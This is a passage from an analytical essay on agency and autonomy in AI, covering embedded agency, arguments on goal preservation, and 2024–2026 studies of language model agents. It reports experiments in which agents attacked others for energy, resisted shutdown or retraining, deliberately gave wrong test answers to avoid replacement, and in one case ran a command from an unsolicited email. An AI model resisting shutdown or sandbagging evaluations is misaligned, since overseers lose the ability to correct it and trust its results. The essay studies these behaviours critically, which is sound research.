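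Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant criticised the fixed boundary from within the theory of rational agents. In *Embedded Agency* (2019) they compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and affects it only through the controls. A real agent is more like a robot inside the game, made of the same material as everything else there. They describe four resulting problems:

- **Decisions.** An agent that is part of the world may be able to predict its own choice. It then becomes unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it chose differently.
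- **Models.** The agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world, which includes the agent itself.
- **Delegation.** The agent can modify itself or build a successor, and needs some assurance that the result will pursue its goals.
- **Subsystems.** The agent consists of parts, and these may work against one another.

As in AIXI, the environment in Richens and colleagues' theorem is a list of states that excludes the agent's own machinery. LeCun's agent is a mixed case. Its costs can depend on the heat and charge of its own body, but its perception module supplies these readings much as it supplies information about the outside world.

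Demski and Garrabrant agree with enactivists that an engineer's diagram of inputs and outputs does not make a boundary real. For enactivists, an agent has to produce the boundary itself, and its goals come from doing so. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent could reason well without such a boundary, and they accept goals that come from elsewhere. An agent can be embedded without producing itself. A delivery robot, for example, is fully embedded because anyone can unplug or rewire it, but it produces none of its own parts. Any organism that makes itself out of its surroundings is part of them, however, so enactive agents face all four problems in *Embedded Agency*. The enactive literature offers a criterion for which parts belong to the agent, which *Embedded Agency* lacks, but contains much less about how an agent could plan with an incomplete model or trust its own future self.

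### Would an autonomous machine keep its goals?

The problem of delegation raises the question of whether an agent that could rewrite its own goals would do so. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent would usually protect its goals. He imagines a book lover whom an arsonist wants to change into someone who enjoys burning books. Suppose she expects to save 10,000 books if she stays as she is. She foresees that her altered self would be perfectly happy but would save none. She judges the change by her current values, and it would mean 10,000 fewer books saved, so she refuses it.

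Nick Bostrom reached the same conclusion in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) about final goals, the goals an agent pursues for their own sake. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals because others will then trust it. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so an agent with a trivial goal would not necessarily abandon it as it became more intelligent. On this view, a machine that reasoned better would hold on more firmly to the goals its designer gave it.

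Wolfhart Totschnig rejects this view in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He complains that engineers call a machine autonomous if it pursues a fixed goal without guidance, whereas philosophers mean the ability to choose one's own goal. He thinks the argument for goal preservation relies on mistaken assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

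Totschnig is right that a goal is less separable from knowledge than the argument assumes. Peter de Blanc described a technical version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent defines its goal in terms of its current model of the world. If it replaces that model with a better one, the things it valued may no longer appear in it, and the agent has to decide what the old goal now refers to. In the maze robot, learning partly determined what the supplied goal meant. The goal image showed a particular position of the legs, but the top level of the robot's model did not represent legs, so at that level any posture in the right place counted as reaching the goal. LeCun's permanent drives have the same weakness. They score states as the perception module describes them, and that module learns, so a drive's effect can change even if an engineer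 locks its formula.

A defender of goal preservation can reply that the agent is translating its goal rather than replacing it, and would choose the translation closest to what it wanted before. This reply works only where the old goal favours one translation over the others. Otherwise the book lover's reasoning gives no answer, because she can no longer count the books each option would save. But Totschnig needs to show more than this, because an agent forced to reinterpret its goal when its old concepts break down has not yet decided for itself what to pursue.

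Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, treat the difference as one of degree. They connect autonomy to having goals of one's own, and describe a progression from systems with imposed goals, to systems that choose among given goals, to systems that develop new ones and can change their goals to resolve conflicts between motives. The robots that wait for a goal image are at the bottom of this scale. LeCun's full design would be somewhat higher because its configurator could shift the weight between drives, but its fixed cost would keep it from the top. Gomila and Müller also think a full agent requires self-sustaining processes, which they considered far beyond the technology of the time.

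Constitutive theorists have reason to be dissatisfied with both sides. For Omohundro and Bostrom, a machine has reason to survive because it cannot achieve its goal if it is destroyed, so survival is a means to an end supplied from outside. Enactivists reverse this order and derive an organism's other goals from its need to continue. They also have no reason to accept Totschnig's standard of full autonomy, because they count a bacterium as autonomous even though it never reconsiders whether to go on living.

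## Language model agents (2022–2026)

A language model agent gets its goals from several groups of people at different times, whereas a robot arm that searches for a way to reach a photographed state gets its goal from whoever took the photograph. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, in November 2022. By spring 2023 programmers were building what they called agents by connecting language models to software that stored notes, called other programs and kept restarting the model until it had finished a task.

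### Where the goals come from

The process starts with pretraining. An algorithm gives the network the beginning of a text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example "Elephants don't play", which a network might at first continue with "purple" and later with "chess". OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Engineers chose prediction error as the measure of success, but the texts are full of people who pursue goals and try to stay alive, so a network that predicts the texts well also learns to write like those people.

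In later training, engineers show the model examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that a second model rates as following a set of written principles. For mathematics and programming, they also reward sound chains of reasoning. After this training, the model tends to behave like an assistant that completes tasks.

Whoever deploys the model adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of every session, and the user adds a task. The surrounding software determines which tools the model can call, which notes it sees from earlier sessions, and when it runs, so programmers also draw the agent's boundary. Even the absence of a wish to survive can come from an instruction. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLife* that the default system prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents, included the sentence "You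 have no independent goals" and an instruction not to pursue self-preservation.

In everyday use, these agents have a lot of what Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy, but much less control over their goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the model made most of those about how to do it.

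### Which part is the individual?

We need to specify what a language model agent is before we can say whether it produces itself. The agent could be the weights (the parameters fixed by training), a running instance (one session with its growing text), or the whole assembly of model, software, stored files and online accounts.

The weights are a poor candidate for what makes an agent an individual. They normally stay the same while people use the model, and one set can serve many unrelated conversations at once. Two of the agents in the OpenLife experiment, sami and uro, ran on the same Anthropic model but kept separate memories, and one mainly wrote essays while the other composed music. If they were two individuals, something other than the weights distinguished them.

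A running instance is more active, because each token it produces becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. This is a little like the habits that Egbert and Barandiaran simulated, in which a robot's movements strengthened the markers that caused them. But the text does nothing to maintain the computer. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing, and even when it is processing nothing.

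The assembly has the best claim, because the agent can change parts of it. The OpenLife agents rewrote files describing who they were and how they should act, and the software loaded these files at the start of the next session. The files do not depend on a particular model, so sami would presumably remain the same agent if someone replaced its model. A cell also keeps its organisation while its molecules change, but it replaces them itself.

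### Two verdicts from 2024

In a paper published in July 2024 and revised in 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had helped formulate in 2009. They concluded that ChatGPT and similar systems fail two of them and partly fail the third.

A language model fails the individuality condition because people and outside tools maintain it, and its own activity neither produces nor affects it. It fails the normativity condition because engineers define its errors from outside and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. As evidence, the paper cites the fact that a model often continues after a mistake without correcting it, although it can usually find the mistake when asked.

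Barandiaran and Almendros give a more qualified verdict on interactional asymmetry. A chatbot waits for a prompt and has no memory apart from the text in its context. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself. They accept that adding memory, planning and tools makes the model more of a source of what happens, but do not think this is enough for agency. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the texts it learned from. They leave open whether future digital systems could be agents.

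In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define agency without requiring an agent to be alive or conscious. On their account, three things always influence an agent's actions and the goals it forms: what it has learned and achieved so far, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the surroundings themselves. Its actions and goals must also change these three things, and it must develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open all sorts of other objects.

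Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, like Castelfranchi, hold that an agent's first goals are given to it, so a machine whose first goals come from outside can still be an agent. They require that the individual's own history shape its later goals. They say that a single-celled organism regulates itself but reacts according to its kind, not according to what it has learned as an individual. A bacterium is therefore not an agent on their account, although it is one on the constitutive view.

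They also concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but they found the missing pieces in two systems from 2023. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had filled a simulated town with characters that remembered what they did and revised their plans. When a prompt gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, it invited nine others, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters were arguably agents within the simulation. Coscientist, built by Daniil Boiko and colleagues, carried out real chemistry experiments, but it had only four fixed modules and kept nothing from one experiment to the next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining a lasting memory like that of the characters with Coscientist's access to the real world, and letting the system add new modules.

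### What later agents changed

Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to say whether language models could even behave as if they were agents, because small errors accumulate when nobody intervenes. They imagined a system that is 98 per cent accurate at designing and following a cake recipe but still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the system never corrects itself, it will complete only about 36 per cent of 50-step tasks without an error.

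Agents have since become much more reliable over long tasks. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the length of task that AI can reliably complete has recently doubled about every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. This estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, and is close to the most that its tests could measure.

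Agents also do a substantial share of the work of building their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but it is still strong evidence of behavioural autonomy in a demanding field, although people supervised the work and the company decided what it was for.

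These changes affect the two verdicts differently. The OpenLife agents kept memories for weeks, and a background process wrote them a new skill when they lacked one. They therefore had both features that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found missing from Coscientist, and they seem to qualify as agents on their account. They also ran on a timer whose interval they could change, so they could act without waiting for a message, which weakens the complaint that language models only react. The changes do not affect the objections about individuality and normativity, because even an agent that works for 16 hours and remembers everything it did has not built or repaired any of the equipment that runs it.

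### A simulated world in which agents could starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for signs that language models already try to preserve themselves. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, they put agents running on eight models into a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 computer model of competition for resources. The agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 squares and could see only the squares near them. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and a food source supplied 50. Agents could also message each other, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

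When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

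In another test, the prompt told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but complied in only a third of trials when they had to cross a poisoned area that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poisoned area every time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that pretraining on human writing gives models survival-oriented ways of making decisions, and also refer to "genuine survival instincts". The first claim is plausible for some of the models, but the second goes well beyond the evidence, since most models never attacked and three always walked into the poison. The prompt also told the agents that they could "die" and that they could "attack and kill" others for energy. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar tendencies when they used milder words for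 attacking, but they kept the wording about dying.

They also added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent. They took this as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct. Imitation explains the drop at least as well, because the sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing without changing the rules about energy. The drop may also be partly chance. The reported averages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials both with and without the sentence.

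### OpenLife: agents that had to pay their way

In the simulation, an agent's death removed its marker from a grid but did not change the model. In OpenLife, Masumori and a larger group gave agents real money that could run out. The agents began with a fixed balance of 600 dollars and had to earn more before it was gone. Every call to a language model used part of an agent's budget, and an agent that spent it all counted as dead.

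The experiment began in March 2026, and the published results cover about twelve weeks. Of the six agents, two ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a smaller model that the researchers ran themselves. The agents could use online services, publish work and take payments. Nobody assigned them tasks, but people opened accounts for them, repaired faults and installed changes that the agents requested.

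Each agent stored its experience as a network of short statements. A language model judged from the statements' meaning which ones were related and how strongly. After ten weeks, the main part of the agent sami's network had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. A language model also assessed in words how the agents' actions had turned out, with no numerical reward, and recurring lessons could enter the file that guided later behaviour.

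Early on, the timer woke sami, the first agent, every five minutes through the night, and sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami chose its name and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next self that would wake and read it. Another agent, liv, ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent the email. The agents later began recording how much they trusted each contact and set up a system for vouching for one another.

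The agents also became easier to tell apart by the content of their unprompted text. The researchers' measure of this rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. But the agents remained almost indistinguishable when they talked with one another.

No agent earned enough to support itself before its money ran out, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day. In June a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of sami's essays, the first income that any of the agents had earned on its own. Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' failure on both their design and online requirements for phone numbers and proof of being human. They also observe that a model that solves an assigned problem well is much worse at finding the problems it needs to solve to keep itself going.

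At first the agents mostly answered people or one another, but later most of their messages were self-initiated. Self-initiated messages rose steeply after late April, when the researchers removed the instruction against self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The researchers admit that they cannot separate the effect of these words from anything that emerged by itself. There was no comparison group, the design kept changing, and the agents could find out what the project was about.

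Masumori and colleagues do not claim that their agents are operationally closed or autopoietic. The agents do change themselves by rewriting their own files, but this covers only a small part of what they need. The threat of death was also a rule the researchers could change, and they did so when the agents would otherwise have died.

An agent that earned 15 dollars every day would come closer, because its work would keep open the account it needs to run. It would resemble Villalobos and Dewhurst's fuel-seeking Turing machine, which secures its own supplies but makes none of its parts. A defender could reply that people also buy food and pay surgeons, and that the agent's fees might help pay for new chips. However, the computers that run a commercial model serve many other customers and would exist without this one. If the agent stopped earning, its files would remain intact on a disk until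 someone paid to restart it, whereas a person who stops eating eventually dies and cannot be revived.

### Three explanations of self-preservation

An agent that resists being switched off may do so because its task requires it to keep running. Theorists of goal preservation would expect this explanation, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) applies it to current agents, attributing their behaviour to pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of their situation rather than to a survival instinct. Alternatively, the agent may be imitating how people and fictional machines in its training texts respond to threats. A third possibility is that the agent exists only through its own activity, so stopping would destroy it as starvation destroys a cell.

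Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, provide the best evidence for telling these apart. They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to carry out its own shutdown. They define self-preservation purely as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. It occurred in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

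Their most useful experiments changed one condition at a time. Across twelve scenarios, agents preserved themselves and gave the task as their reason in 12 per cent of all episodes, and gave their own fate as the reason in 10 per cent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the task-related cases fell to about 6 per cent and the cases related to the agent's fate did not change. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the fate-related cases fell to 3 per cent and the task-related cases stayed at 12. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but the two kinds of behaviour responded to different conditions.

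Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what a decision would harm. A programming agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 per cent) as when it would remove them (51 per cent). These results favour the first explanation, if it is extended to include concern for the people who depend on the work. But agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. Concern for the assigned task does not easily explain this difference.

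It isn't evidence that the agents depend on their own activity either. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, played the person and wrote the results of every tool call, so no weights were at risk. The agents may have responded to the description of their deletion because deletion would stop them from pursuing some goal, or because characters in their training texts resist it. Changing the fate described cannot separate these explanations, because it changes both the apparent consequences and the story.

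Other changes could separate them.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires the agent to continue | Let a reliable successor finish the task, but still threaten the agent with deletion | The agent stops resisting |
| The agent imitates survival talk | Keep the task and the consequences the same, but remove talk of death and survival from the prompt, or from the training texts | The agent resists less |
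| The agent exists only through its own activity | Stop the agent's activity, but leave its power supply and every other outside support in place | The agent's parts run down anyway |

The first two explanations can both be true of one agent, so an experiment should vary the successor and the wording independently. The third concerns how the agent persists. A researcher would test it by stopping the agent's activity and checking whether the agent falls apart, regardless of what it says or does about survival. A bacterium passes this test because a cell with a blocked metabolism falls apart even when it has plenty of food, while a language model agent fails because its weights and files stay the same.

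The third test also depends on what counts as the agent. Zhang and colleagues classify an agent's protection of its own subagent, or of another instance of the same model, as self-preservation. This makes sense if the agent is the model or the whole assembly, but if the agent is a single running instance, it is protecting something other than itself.

### Can training give an agent goals of its own?

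In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, separate two questions that discussions of autonomy often merge, namely whether a system can judge its own success and whether the standard of success comes from the system. They think a reinforcement learner can judge its own success, since it can evaluate a whole course of action by its results, including delayed ones. But it lacks a standard of its own, because someone else defines the reward. They think language models have neither the ability nor the standard, since these models learn by imitating human writing and cannot assess their output without "outsourcing evaluation to external signals".

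That description fits pretraining better than it fits current agents. As Barandiaran and Almendros explain, developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models. A programming agent can run its code, see that a test fails and try something else. Relying on an external signal such as the test result is not a defect in itself, since a bacterium also has to detect sugar to swim towards it. The answer to Rafiee and Sutton's first question therefore seems to be yes, at least where the agent can check its work. Their second objection still applies, because people decide what the training rewards. They also leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, suggesting that it could involve its battery, hardware or learned skills.

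The best reply on behalf of learned goals uses van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account, on which later goals belong to the agent if they grew out of its own history and now guide what it does, regardless of who set the reward. The agent sami wrote a book of essays without being told to, after other ways of earning money had failed and the agents had turned to writing that only they could produce. Constitutive theorists would also require that the agent have something at stake, but a defender of learned goals can ask why a goal that organises months of activity must meet that condition.

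Someone else can easily change such goals, which is the difficulty for this reply. When the OpenLife researchers edited a few lines of text, the agents' behaviour soon changed considerably. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil themselves require that an agent's actions not result from outside manipulation, and they warn that overly detailed starting instructions could stunt its development as an individual. To test how much an agent's goals depend on its history, researchers could start several agents with the same model and prompt, let them have different experiences, and then remove the prompt. If the agents kept pursuing different goals, the prompt could not explain the difference. The OpenLife results do not yet show this, because the measure of divergence combines all six agents, most of which ran on different models.
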